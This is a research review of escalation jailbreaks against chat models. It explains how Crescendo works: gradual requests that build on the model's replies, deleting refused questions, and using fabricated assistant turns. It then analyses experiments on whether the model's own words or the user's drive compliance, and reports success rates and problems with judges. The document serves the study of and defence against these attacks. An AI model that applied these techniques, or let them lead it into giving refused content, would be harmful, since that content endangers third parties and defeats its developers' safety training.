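# Model-Authored and User-Authored Context in Escalation Jailbreaks

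## Who writes the text that an escalation jailbreak relies on?

A jailbreak is an input that leads a chat model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks fit in one message, but an escalation jailbreak takes a conversation that moves in small steps from harmless requests to one the model would refuse if the user made it directly. The model receives that last request together with all the earlier turns (the conversation history). The user wrote the requests in that history (the user-authored context), and the model generated the replies (the model-authored context). Either could lead the model to answer.

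A harmless invented example follows the same pattern. A bookshop instructs its chat assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel. When a customer asks outright who stole the silver spoon, the assistant politely refuses. Another customer asks who was staying at the house, and the assistant lists a cook, a gardener and a niece. She asks where each of them was that night, and the assistant says that the cook was at her sister's and the gardener was in hospital. She then asks whom that leaves, and the assistant names the niece. The cause may have been the customer's gradual approach, or it may have been the assistant's own earlier answers, which had all but named the thief.

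### How a chat model receives a conversation

Every chat model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for users of a popular software library, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". A small program called the chat template joins all the messages into one sequence and labels each turn as system (the developer's standing instructions), user, assistant or tool (a program whose output the model has asked for). After the user's latest message, the template usually adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model writes on from there. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The same mechanism allows prefilling, where a developer writes the opening of the assistant's current reply and the model continues it.

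Role markers differ from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral's template brackets the user's messages while Zephyr's labels each speaker. Experiments on role labels have to account for this. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) studies whether models flag errors more readily when the same text carries a different role label. It lists the exact markers for every model it covers, reasoning that an effect that appears across such varied markers cannot come from any single template. Some templates lack a role. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 received a system prompt telling them to be safe, but Gemma-2 did not because it has no system role. A difference between Gemma and the other two could come from the missing prompt or from the model itself.

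Role labels can also set priority. For its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI ranks conflicting instructions in this order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The model's own earlier messages therefore rank below the user's. But the order applies to instructions, and an earlier reply is seldom an instruction, so the order alone does not determine how strongly a reply influences the next answer.

The model retains nothing between turns. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells developers in *Using the Messages API* that they always send the full conversational history. Both companies now offer to store the conversation so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still needs the transcript as input, and OpenAI still bills the earlier tokens in a stored chain as input tokens. The model therefore reads its earlier answers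 again on every turn. Anthropic instructs developers to add each reply to the list unchanged, as an assistant message, before they add the next user message. However, the model doesn't have to have written those assistant messages, and Anthropic expressly permits synthetic ones.

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the model-authored context in later turns may include this reasoning or only the visible replies. Under the gpt-oss format, developers should drop the reasoning from later input once the model has given its final answer, unless the model called tools while reasoning. Some of OpenAI's hosted models can read the reasoning from earlier turns again. A finding about context with only visible replies may not hold when the reasoning is included, or the reverse.

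### Refusal and escalation

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. The paper calls this method brittle when a prompt obscures that intent. An escalation jailbreak does so because no single turn needs to state the goal. For its GPT-5 models, OpenAI switched to safe-completions, a training method that focuses on whether the output is safe rather than on a yes-or-no judgment of the user's intent, and rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. A model trained this way may answer in general terms and leave out harmful details.

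Russinovich, Salem and Eldan developed Crescendo, the standard escalation jailbreak, at Microsoft and described it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). It opens with an innocuous question near the target subject. Each later request refers to the model's latest reply and asks for slightly more, so the user hardly needs to name the target. In an automated version, a second language model writes the requests while a judge model tracks progress. If the target model refuses, the program deletes the refused question from the target's history and tries another, up to ten times. The final history therefore usually contains only requests that the model granted. The paper attributes the attack's success to the model's tendency to follow patterns and attend to recent text, "especially text generated by the LLM itself", and offers some small experiments as evidence. It also argues that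 Crescendo gets past defences that react mainly to the user's prompts.

Other attacks supply fabricated assistant turns, text presented to the model as its own earlier replies although it never generated them.

### Scoring compliance

Any claim about what makes a model comply depends on its compliance rate, the share of requests that it fulfils without material withholding. A partial answer, such as a bookshop assistant's reply that "one of the three was lying", does not count. For requests that break their rules, developers tend to publish the reverse figure, the rate of harmless responses. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* (August 2025) gives rates of 98.76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27 per cent for Claude Opus 4 on single requests with no prior conversation. In July 2026 Anthropic again reported high single-turn rates for Claude Opus 5 and assessed multi-turn behaviour separately.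 Separate assessment is useful because a model can do well on single requests and still comply with harmful ones over a conversation.

Papers on attacks report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having obtained the refused content. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 multi-turn methods, counts an attack as successful if the judge's score reaches a fixed threshold at any turn within a fixed number of turns. The result depends on both the threshold and the turn limit. *PsychoPass* (2026) runs Crescendo with a judge that scores each reply from 0 to 1, counts 0.8 as success, and allows eight turns and two retractions. The result depends just as much on how repeated attempts are counted. When Russinovich and colleagues attacked GPT-4, now mainly of historical interest, their automated Crescendo succeeded in 56.2 per cent of attempts on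 average, but in 98 per cent of tasks if a single successful attempt was enough.

The judge is usually another model, and judges err in different directions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 model answers. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97.4 per cent of the answers that people considered harmful, but about one in six of the answers it flagged were harmless according to the human votes. Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, caught between 6 and 65 per cent of the harmful answers. The choice of judge can also change which model appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack on two older Claude models where a rule-based judge found 24 per cent success against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a chat-model judge found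 64 and 36 per cent respectively.

Experiments on the conversation history compare success rates with and without part of it. Using the same judge for both conditions cancels some of its errors, but not necessarily all. In the bookshop example, the final reply only identifies the culprit, "the niece." A judge that reads only that reply may give it a very low score, whereas a judge that reads the whole conversation can tell that it reveals the ending. Without the history, the assistant might write a full paragraph about the culprit that scores higher only because it is longer.

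### Two texts that grow together

Write *u* for the user's earlier turns, *a* for the assistant's earlier turns and *q* for the final request. The quantity of interest is

P(comply | *u*, *a*, *q*),

the probability that the model complies given all three. To learn how much the model's own replies contribute, one would hold *u* and *q* fixed, change *a*, and see how far the probability moves.

In a live conversation, the user writes u₁, the model answers with a₁, the user reads a₁ and writes u₂, and so on until *q*. Each reply depends on the earlier requests, and each request after the first depends on the earlier replies, so two conversations that differ in *a* will normally differ in *u* and *q* as well. If the assistant had declined to say where the gardener was, the customer would not have asked whom that leaves. The attacker's deletions make the effect of *a* even harder to isolate.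 When the attacker deletes refused questions from the record, the model accepts every recorded request in the successful conversations, so acceptance will be correlated with success whether or not it causes any.

Li and colleagues note that attacks which organise their requests more carefully also produce longer histories, so it is unclear whether the organisation or the length makes them succeed. They therefore compared three approaches on four models released in 2024: the harmful request on its own, the same request repeated with small changes after each refusal, and a staged escalation. The success rates were 12, 18 and 71 per cent against GPT-4o, and 34, 37 and 96 per cent against Llama-3. Repetition lengthens a conversation without escalating it, and it raised the success rates very little, which is fair evidence that length alone is not the cause. However, the comparison does not separate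 the effect of the user's text from that of the model's, because both differ between repetition and escalation. Under repetition the user insists and the model refuses, while under escalation the user makes innocent requests and the model helps.

Even when an experiment separates the user's earlier turns from the model's replies, their effects may not add up to the effect of the whole history. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model complies 5 per cent of the time when it sees *q* alone, 20 per cent with only the user's earlier turns added, 25 per cent with only the replies added, and 80 per cent with both. Removing the replies lowers compliance by 60 points, and removing the user's turns lowers it by 55. These drops total 115 points, although the whole history added only 75. If the two middle figures were each 75 per cent instead, removing either half would lower compliance by only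 5 points, making each seem unimportant, yet removing both would bring the rate down to 5 per cent. An experiment that removes only the replies therefore measures what they add when the user's turns are already there, not their share of the total effect.

### What the replies contribute

Model-authored context contains information that the next request can build on, such as names, facts, a list, or a draft. It also shows prior compliance, meaning that the model granted, or appears to have granted, earlier requests in the conversation. An ordinary helpful reply provides both and an ordinary refusal provides neither, so the two cannot be separated in ordinary conversations.

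Two variations on the bookshop example separate the information from the precedent. In the first, the customer copies the alibis from a review on another website and pastes them into her message, so the assistant has the information but has not yet told her anything. In the second, the assistant gives away the ending of a different novel before she asks about the spoon. This sets a precedent, an earlier acceptance that may affect the next answer, but gives no clue to the theft. If the pasted alibis are enough to get the niece's name, the information was responsible, and if the other novel's ending is enough, the precedent was.

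If an escalation jailbreak works because of the information in the conversation, an attacker who finds that information elsewhere doesn't need the model's earlier cooperation, and the remedy is to judge what the final answer would add to what the user already has. A model influenced by its own earlier replies, however, could be swayed by harmless ones, or even by a forged reply in which it appears to agree.

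Experimenters can alter the input in a few ways and observe the change. In the table below, to "mask" the replies means to block the model's attention to those tokens so that they cannot influence later ones.

| Intervention | What a change in compliance can isolate | What it cannot isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop *u* and *a*, keep *q* | The worth of the whole history for that request | Which author's text mattered; *q* may also refer to turns that are gone |
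| Drop *a* only | What the replies add, information and yes together, when the user's turns remain | Information from prior compliance; the input is also odd, with requests that nobody answered |
| Mask *a* | The same, with the length and layout of the conversation intact | Information from prior compliance; later user turns still echo the replies |
| Move *a* into the user's turn | The effect of the assistant's role label on the same words | Information from prior compliance, because the moved text still shows both |
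| Replace *a* with a forged acceptance that contains no information | The effect of an apparent yes | What real replies do, with their content and the model's own style |
| Replace *a* with a forged refusal | The effect of an apparent no, if the comparison is a forged yes equally empty of content | The effect of the no, if the comparison is the original replies, since the information has gone too |
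| Reword *q* so that it stands alone | How far success depends on a request that points back to the history | Which author's text mattered; the plainer wording may itself provoke a refusal |

No single row of the table separates all the factors. Moving the model's replies into the user's turn keeps their information but changes their apparent author, so it gives some evidence about the effect of authorship. It may also change the text's priority, since a model that follows OpenAI's order ranks user text above assistant text. Masking the replies requires access to the model's internals, which in practice limits it to open models, and the mask has to cover every later token. If the user's second message can still attend to the model's first reply, the reply's content reaches the end of the context through that message.

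The user's words are another kind of leak, which masking cannot stop. The customer asked her last question because she had read the alibis. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) keeps the attacker's queries unchanged and measures how much of the earlier query history can be removed. This tests only how much history the model needs once the later queries have been written. The attacker may have needed a reply to write the next request even if the model doesn't need that reply to answer it.

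*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) compares the full Crescendo conversation with three alternatives: the same text in a single user prompt, the conversation with the earlier replies masked, and the attacker's objective as one direct request. The direct request differs from the full conversation in both history and wording, so either could explain a gap between them. The missing control is to reword *q* while keeping the history. In the bookshop example, that means changing only the last line, from "whom does that leave?" to "who stole the spoon?". If the assistant now refuses, it answered the indirect question because it failed to recognise it as a request for the ending, not because its earlier answers had made it willing to give the ending away. If it still names the niece, something in the history did change its answer, and the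 other rows of the table are the way to find out what.

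## What did the first Crescendo experiments show about the model's own words?

Russinovich and colleagues introduced Crescendo in a paper released in April 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The paper already included a small version of the control that closed the previous section, in which the last request is reworded and the history stays unchanged. The researchers ran it for another purpose, and its result supports a conclusion they did not draw.

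The Crescendo paper claims that a model follows patterns and recent text, especially text it wrote itself. This is a claim about both context and authorship. The paper hypothesizes that the model keeps producing related content until there is enough of it to "essentially override its safety alignment". Microsoft gave the same explanation on its security blog, writing that the attack exploits the model's own responses. The paper also compares the method to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone who has granted a small favour becomes more likely to grant a large one.

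Russinovich and Salem (2025), in the USENIX article *Crescendo*, first tested how context affects a model's next words. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from 2023, a friendly remark from one man to another and measured the probability that the next remark would contain a certain swear word. The probability rose as they added angrier and angrier sentences to the context. They present this as a test of the idea that the conversation conditions the model. But they wrote all of those sentences themselves, and a language model continues text in the same register, whoever wrote it. The result therefore cannot show that the model gives its own words more weight than other people's.

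### Three requests about swearing

The next experiment uses a real conversation with the same model to elicit a paragraph containing a common swear word. Request A asks for a short history of English profanity, B for a short history of that word, and C for a paragraph using "it". A variant, C′, replaces "it" with the word's usual euphemism, which B also uses.

The authors measured success by the probability that LLaMA-2 70B's first word would be "Sure", and failure by the probability that it would be "I", rather than by scoring whole replies. They chose these words because the model tends to open an acceptance with "Sure" and a refusal with "I" (as in "I cannot"). The percentages below are therefore the model's probabilities for one word at one point in one text, so 99.9 per cent does not mean that 999 out of 1,000 conversations succeeded.

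| Final request | What the history held before it | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| B (history of the one word) | nothing | 36.2% |
| B (history of the one word) | request A and its reply | 99.99% |
| C (paragraph using "it") | request B and its reply | 17.3% |
| C (paragraph using "it") | both earlier requests and their replies | 99.9% |
| C′ (paragraph, with the euphemism) | both earlier requests and their replies | under 1% |

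Putting A in front of B raised the success of B from about a third to near certainty. A added both the user's question about profanity in general (*u*) and the model's reply (*a*) to the context. The question alone may have caused the increase by framing the conversation as a lesson in the history of language. The reply could equally have caused it, because it discusses the subject at length and shows the model agreeing to discuss it. Since *u* and *a* changed together, the comparison measures only the effect of the whole exchange.

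The same holds for C, which succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time after B alone and 99.9 per cent after A and B. The low figure matters more. C followed a *successful* B, so the history already held an acceptance and a text the model had written about the word that C asks for. If one earlier acceptance and relevant model-authored text were enough, C should have done well here. An attacker who started at B would have had about a 6 per cent chance of getting past both steps (0.362 × 0.173).

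The gap of nearly 83 points between the two conditions may reflect more than the missing exchange. In a live conversation, the model's reply to B depends on whether A came before it, so if the model wrote that reply afresh in each condition, the two versions probably differed, perhaps in how freely they used the word.

C′ has the same history as C and differs only in the user's final message. Success fell from 99.9 per cent with C to under 1 per cent with C′. Russinovich and colleagues introduced this comparison to show that using the model's output works better than stating the task explicitly. Russinovich and Salem likewise conclude that a model complies more readily when the prompts follow up on its own outputs.

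Request C means nothing without the history, so the history must supply at least the missing noun. But the user named the word in request B and the model wrote about it in reply, so "it" could refer to either text. To find out which of the two mattered, the experimenters would have had to keep one and remove the other. Instead, they varied the user's wording, and the drop shows how much that wording can matter while the model's words stay fixed.

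The result also fits poorly with the idea that a model becomes more compliant because it has already cooperated. By the time C′ arrived, the model had accepted two requests and written two replies on the subject, yet it was still almost certain to refuse a request for the paragraph that used the word. It would write the paragraph only if the user left the word out of the request.

The top two rows of the table, however, show that the history can do more than hide the object of a request behind a pronoun. B also names the word in both conditions, yet one exchange about profanity in general turned a probable refusal into an acceptance. The history made the model willing to discuss a word it was otherwise reluctant to discuss, but not to use that word when asked directly. The paper gives no figure for C′ without any history, so the two exchanges may have raised its figure slightly, from almost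 zero to just below 1 per cent.

### One reply, a sentence at a time

Only one test in the paper changes the model's words while keeping the user's the same. The authors cut the reply to B, the last one before C, down to its first sentence and measured the probabilities of "Sure" and "I" as the opening of the answer to C. They then restored the rest of the reply one sentence at a time, measuring again after each addition. The probability of "Sure" rose as the reply grew, and the fourth sentence had the largest influence. The exception was a sentence that worked against compliance, in which the model reminded the reader of the nature of the task by acknowledging that the word is controversial.

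This is evidence that model-authored context affects the answer, and it hints at which part of that context matters. The history shows the model answering B from the first sentence onward, so the precedent is much the same at every step while the amount of material about the word grows. If the earlier acceptance alone caused the rise in probability, most of the rise should have come with the first sentence. This isn't proof, because a full answer may count as a stronger yes than a single opening line. But the sentence about controversy also suggests that the model was responding to what the sentences said, since it lowered the probability even though it was as much a part of a cooperative reply as the others.

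Russinovich and Salem next removed the fourth sentence and repeated the whole procedure, and the probability still reached 100 per cent. Removing other highly influential sentences produced similar results. They concluded that the generated context as a whole was responsible, not any particular sentence, and they call this the cumulative effect of the conversation.

The removal test supports less than that. When a model still complies after losing one sentence, the remaining sentences were evidently enough. Each sentence may add a small push to the total, or several may each be nearly sufficient, so that any of them can replace the missing one, as in the second set of invented figures in the previous section. The climbing curve is better evidence for small pushes that add up. But it comes from one reply read in one order, and a sentence that arrives when the probability is already close to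 100 per cent can barely raise it, however strong the sentence's effect would be earlier in the reply.

In the table, C succeeded only 17.3 per cent of the time when the history contained just B and the complete reply to it. The sentence-by-sentence curve ends at 100 per cent, which agrees with the table only if request A and its reply were still in the history. So the reply to B led the model to comply with C when it followed the earlier exchange, but usually failed to without it. The rise in the curve therefore does not measure how much of the jailbreak is due to the model's own words.

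The most serious gap is that the experiments never replaced the model's reply with other text. As the reply grows, it becomes more relevant as well as longer, and neutral sentences of the same length, under the same assistant label, would have separated the effects of length and relevance. Pasting the reply into the user's message would have tested the effect of authorship. Because the paper never compares the same text under two authors, it doesn't directly test its claim that a model attends *especially* to what it wrote itself. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, a later study of the model's internals under Crescendo, does at least compare the replies with the same content in a user prompt.

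### Refusals that the target never sees

In the swearing conversation, the model agreed to each request on the way to C. Chat models often refuse during an escalation. When the authors ran Crescendo by hand and a model refused, they edited the question and sent it again, or opened a new chat if the service had no edit function. They limited themselves to four attempts per task.

When a separate judge marks a question as refused or filtered, the automated version deletes it from the target's history but keeps it in the attacking model's record with a note that it failed. The published algorithm allows ten deletions and counts each deleted question as a round. A standard run has only ten rounds, so every refusal that the judge detects is deleted from the target's history. In longer runs the deletions can run out, and refusals after that point stay in the history.

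Backtracking therefore lets the attacker select model-authored context. The model wrote every reply in the final history, but the attacker chose which ones to keep, erasing refusals and trying other questions. After a few rounds the transcript contains no refusals, which misrepresents how the model behaved. The model sees only this transcript when it writes its next reply.

Russinovich and colleagues measured how much deleting refusals from the conversation history helped the attack on GPT-4, using 15 tasks and allowing 0, 5 or 10 deletions. The benefit varied by task. One political misinformation task succeeded every time without any deletions, whereas a request for an extremist manifesto proved difficult when refusals had to stay. They then raised the number of rounds from 10 to 20, which made up for some of the lost deletions but not all of them. Twenty rounds without deletions give the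 attacker at least as many questions as ten rounds with ten deletions, which suggests that more attempts alone can't explain the advantage of the cleaner history.

Still, deleting the model's refusal also deletes the user's question that provoked it, which was presumably the most openly suspicious thing the user had said so far. Each deletion leaves the model with less evidence that the user may have harmful aims. To isolate the effect of the refusal, an experimenter would have to keep the question and change only the answer.

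Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, came closer to this. They kept the final request fixed, inserted a refusal into the history, and found that compliance fell, most of all when the refusal came late or replaced the opening exchange. This supports the view that keeping refusals out of the history helps an attacker. However, in tests on two models from 2024, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, found that deleting refused turns helped only when the attacker kept a record of what had failed. Without that record, the attacker did no better than one that left every refusal in place. Backtracking therefore helps partly by giving information to the person or program writing the next question, and that information reaches the target only through the user's words.

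### Replies that shape the next question

The model's replies can also matter apart from how the model treats its own text, because the attacker can use them to decide what to ask. The Crescendo paper includes a test of this, presented as a test of transfer between models. The researchers took the questions from successful attacks on other models and put them, unaltered, to GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. Some of the questions referred to text that the original model had written but the new target had not. The researchers kept these questions, reasoning that the result would then be a lower bound.

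The transfer test keeps the user's script fixed and has a different model write the replies. The attacks transferred on most tasks. On the easiest task, both targets still complied at least 90 per cent of the time, so the user's questions did not need to fit the replies very closely. But attacks written for the target itself worked better, and on two of the hardest tasks the success rate fell almost to zero when the questions had been written for another model. On those tasks, it seems to have mattered that each question responded to what the target had just said. Because the new target still wrote its own replies, the test cannot show how well the script would have worked without any.

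Two years later, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made a more systematic comparison by swapping components among five multi-turn attacks with other conditions held fixed. Replacing Crescendo's method for writing questions with those of other attacks lowered success substantially. Changing the rules for retrying and restarting made a more moderate difference. The two most successful attacks, Crescendo among them, write each question after seeing the latest reply, while the other three plan their questions in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better use of the target's responses may explain the difference, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

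They also cut the attackers' resources to ten exchanges in total, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. Crescendo's success rate barely changed on GPT-5 (24.1 per cent with a generous allowance, 24.8 per cent with the small one) and rose by 5 points on GPT-4o. Attackers could still use the three retries to replace a refused question, so this does not show that Crescendo works without selection. It does suggest that Crescendo needs little of it, at least compared with attacks that lost 20 or 30 points under the same limits.

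### How far one swear word can carry the claim

All the direct evidence about the model's own words comes from LLaMA-2 70B and a single mild task. The authors chose this model because they needed access to output probabilities and, by their account, it was the only open aligned model they could use. It was also overly cautious, giving "Sure" little more than a one-in-three chance when B was presented with no history, even though B is a question about a word's etymology that any good dictionary answers. A large effect of context on this model may be smaller on a less cautious one.

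The task is unusual because the user already knows the swear word, whereas in most escalation jailbreaks the user wants something the replies can supply piece by piece, such as facts or a draft. A short history of a swear word is also quite likely to print it, in which case the model had already done most of what C asked before C arrived. Going from mentioning a word to using it is a smaller step than the final one in the attacks that people worry about, so a few sentences of the model's own text may not have as much effect in those attacks.

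The first word is an imperfect measure of compliance. An answer that opens with "Sure" may be too tame for any judge to count as a successful jailbreak, and one that opens with "I" may comply fully. The two words were a reasonable guide on LLaMA-2 70B. They would be a poor guide for a model that OpenAI has trained to give a safe partial answer, or for a model that writes out its reasoning before it replies, since its reasoning may determine whether it complies long before the first visible word appears.

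The paper's headline figures measure how often the complete attack worked on models of 2023 and 2024, but they don't separate the effect of the model's words from the effect of the user's. In manual trials on seven chat systems and ten tasks, with up to four attempts each, Crescendo failed in only one of the 70 combinations. The automated version succeeded in 82.6 per cent of attempts on Gemini-Pro and at least once on each of the 50 tasks. Four rival methods averaged 24 to 42 per cent. On a different set of 100 tasks, 63.2 per cent of attempts on GPT-4 succeeded.

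The original Crescendo results are also out of date. Zhang and colleagues reran Crescendo on 21 models, with limited resources and one judge throughout. It succeeded on 87.4 per cent of tasks with Ministral 3 8B, 62.9 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro, 30.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25.2 per cent with GPT-5 and 21.4 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. The figures for the commercial models may reflect filters around the model as well as the model itself. In a separate run that counted a success only when three judges agreed, GPT-5's rate was 18.3 per cent.

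## How much does compliance fall when the conversation history is taken away?

The plainest test of whether a conversation matters is to send its last request alone and see whether the model still complies. In the notation of the first section, the test measures

P(comply | *u*, *a*, *q*) − P(comply | *q*),

the compliance rate with the whole history minus the rate with none. The Crescendo researchers ran it for one request about swearing, on one model. Later studies ran it on hundreds of requests, and their results range from a rise of more than 30 points to a fall of about 10.

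### Five prompts, or only the fifth

*Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) makes the largest direct comparison of compliance with and without the conversation history. It uses 1,500 scenarios written by GPT-5, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each scenario is a script of five user prompts that opens with general questions and ends with a request the model should refuse. The researchers sent seven models all five prompts, which the models answered one at a time, and then sent the fifth prompt alone in a new conversation.

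Unlike Crescendo's questions, the script does not change in response to the model's answers, so *u* and *q* were the same for all seven models and only *a* differed. This removes one of the confounds described in the first section.

The fifth prompt also repeats the topic and the user's claimed reason for asking, so it makes sense without the history. Removing the first four exchanges therefore keeps much of the user's effort to look respectable. Compliance would fall far more for a request like "whom does that leave?", mainly because the model could no longer tell what the user wanted.

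The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Illegal activities, last prompt alone | Illegal activities, full history | Offensive content, last prompt alone | Offensive content, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7 | 33.5 | 88.0 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9 | 43.9 | 78.8 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6 | 24.1 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8 | 14.4 | 71.2 | 80.8 |
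| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o Mini, a 2024 model, almost never helped with an illegal activity when it saw only the last prompt, but helped a third of the time after four earlier exchanges. The rate for GPT-4o, also from 2024, rose by about as many percentage points from a much higher base. GPT-5, released in August 2025, complied about two thirds as often without the history as with it, so most of its compliance seems not to have depended on the history. GPT-5 Nano's rate on illegal activities hardly changed, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for its two rates overlap.

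Kumarappan and Mujoo weight the two sets equally in their averages, although one is twice as large as the other. They report that conversation history raised GPT-5 Mini's success rate by 0.95 points, but this average combines a rise of 12.5 points on illegal activities with a fall of 10.6 points on offensive content.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance stayed near zero in both conditions, but the model's own refusals may not fully explain this. Google's service sometimes blocked a prompt before the model generated any text, and the researchers counted each block as a refusal. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, also refused almost everything. Because compliance was so low in both conditions, we can learn little from these two models about the effect of the conversation history.

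Kumarappan and Mujoo recommend a defence they call pretext stripping, in which the safety system evaluates the last prompt again without the conversation before it. By their figures, this would have caught nearly all of GPT-4o Mini's failures on illegal activities. It would have helped much less with GPT-5, which complied with 28.9 per cent of those last prompts even without the earlier conversation. It would also miss a last request that looks harmless on its own, like the bookshop customer's.

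### How lenient was the judge?

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the replies. For illegal activities, it was instructed to count any actionable detail as a success. The rules for offensive content were looser and counted any elaboration, quotation marks or a pair of asterisks, because the formatting was taken as a sign that the model had written the article the user asked for. Chat models also use asterisks for bold type. Kumarappan and Mujoo acknowledge that the formatting rule could inflate the rates, but they checked by hand and saw no material effect on the overall trends.

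The judge's loose rules probably account for some of the high rates in the offensive-content columns, and those rates leave little room for the history to add anything. GPT-4o Mini, starting from 88 per cent, could rise by at most 12 points. The rules also matter for GPT-5, because OpenAI trained it to give safe partial answers. A cautious, general reply with one usable detail counts as a success under this judge's rules, although it would not count as compliance without material withholding.

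To check the judge, two researchers labelled a sample of replies using the same rules, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82). The judge matched their final labels 98.0 per cent of the time, with a precision of 0.89 (four false alarms) and a recall of 0.94 (two missed jailbreaks).

Those numbers are consistent only if the sample held about 300 replies, some 34 of them jailbreaks. The published rates imply that about 31 per cent of the experiment's 21,000 final replies counted as jailbreaks, so a representative sample of 300 would have contained over 90. The sample therefore seems to have been weighted towards easy refusals, and the offensive-content rules, where the judge was most likely to go wrong, may have had little testing. Because the human raters followed the same rules as the judge, their agreement shows that it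 applied the rules correctly, but not whether the rules identify harmful answers.

GPT-4o Mini's rise from 0.7 to 33.5 per cent still doesn't look like an artefact of the judging, since the same judge scored both conditions. Comparing the two columns within this study is safer than comparing their levels with another study's, because Zhang and colleagues also found that measured success changes substantially with the judge.

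### Histories that made models more careful

On offensive content, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini complied less often with the history than without it. The difference for GPT-5 Mini is unlikely to be chance, because its confidence intervals (64.0 to 72.1 with history, 75.0 to 82.2 without) do not overlap. The intervals for GPT-4o just touch.

Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that safety training may differ between kinds of harm, so that the conversation makes these models more sensitive to offensive content. The model's own earlier replies are another possible cause. Crescendo deletes refusals, but this script continued to the fifth prompt regardless of the model's answers, so any earlier refusal or warning would still be in the context when the model received the last request. The user's words could also be the cause, since the researchers found in preliminary trials that models refused more when the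 conversation mentioned the sensitive topic more often.

A net change also hides changes in opposite directions. If the history turned 15 refusals into answers and 25 answers into refusals, the table would show only a fall of ten. GPT-5 Nano's near-zero change on illegal activities may also be the result of opposite changes cancelling out.

### What STAR loses without its history

Li and colleagues' study of state-dependent failures removed the components of STAR, a multi-turn jailbreak system, one at a time. STAR uses a second language model to reword a harmful request more softly and to give the conversation a fictional professional role. It runs for up to seven turns, and a judge scores each reply from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as success. Against Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, STAR succeeded on 94.0 per cent of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100.

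Compliance fell by 25.5 points, the largest drop, when the accumulated history was removed and each turn became a separate request. It fell by 17.8 points without the role and 11.6 without the softer wording. Two parts of the system help steer the conversation, and compliance fell by 19.7 points without the retries and 14.7 without the rule for adjusting to the judge's scores.

Li and colleagues conclude that the failures fundamentally depend on the model conditioning on earlier turns. The history clearly helped, but if the 25.5-point loss comes off the full 94.0 per cent, STAR still succeeded about 68 per cent of the time without it. Each request kept the role and the soft wording, both of which come from the user's side, and the system could try several times.

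The losses also cannot be treated as shares of the total. They add up to 89.3 points, which would leave almost nothing for the harmful request itself, and the components surely overlap. Comparing the combined loss for the role and the wording (29.4 points) with the loss for the history (25.5 points) would therefore not show which author matters more.

STAR also edited the history. When a reply scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or something close to one, STAR kept the user's prompt but replaced the reply with a harmless substitute before the next turn. Part of the model-authored context therefore consisted of fabricated assistant turns. Deleting the history removed the user's prompts, the model's real replies and the substitutes, so the 25.5 points measure their combined effect.

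The retry result comes closest to isolating the effect of editing the history. Li and colleagues report that without retries, refusals stayed in the history and influenced later turns. But retrying also gives the attacker up to three more attempts at a turn, so the 19.7-point difference reflects both the removal of refusals and the extra attempts.

The role labels are also uncertain. The paper's formula builds each prompt from the role description, the accumulated history and the new request. If the researchers sent all of this as a user message, the model saw its earlier replies as text from the user, and the experiment provides little evidence about how models treat turns labeled as their own.

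### Shuffled and shortened histories

Li and colleagues next kept the final request fixed and changed the conversation history before it. When they shuffled the scenes (their name for the successive stretches of dialogue) into three random orders, average compliance fell substantially. It also fell when they cut each scene to the first 30 or 50 per cent of its text, and when they kept only the last one or two scenes.

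The shuffling result shows that the model was responding to more than the amount of compliant text or who wrote it, since shuffling changed neither. The researchers take this as evidence that a conversation moves the model gradually, with each turn preparing it for the next. A simpler explanation is that a shuffled conversation is hard to follow, so the model may fail to give the harmful answer without being any less willing to give it. Scoring the final answer cannot distinguish a model that has become more cautious from one that is confused.

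Keeping the last two scenes produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, which fits the path account badly. If each cooperative exchange pushed the model a little further, two scenes should have produced more compliance than one. Li and colleagues suggest that a middle scene becomes noise once the opening that explained it is removed. This is plausible, but it would mean that a scene's content matters more than the cooperation it displays.

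The inserted refusals lowered compliance wherever they were placed, but no neutral remark was placed in the same positions for comparison, so some of the fall may come from the interruption. A later section compares forged refusals with forged acceptances.

### How much of a finished attack is needed?

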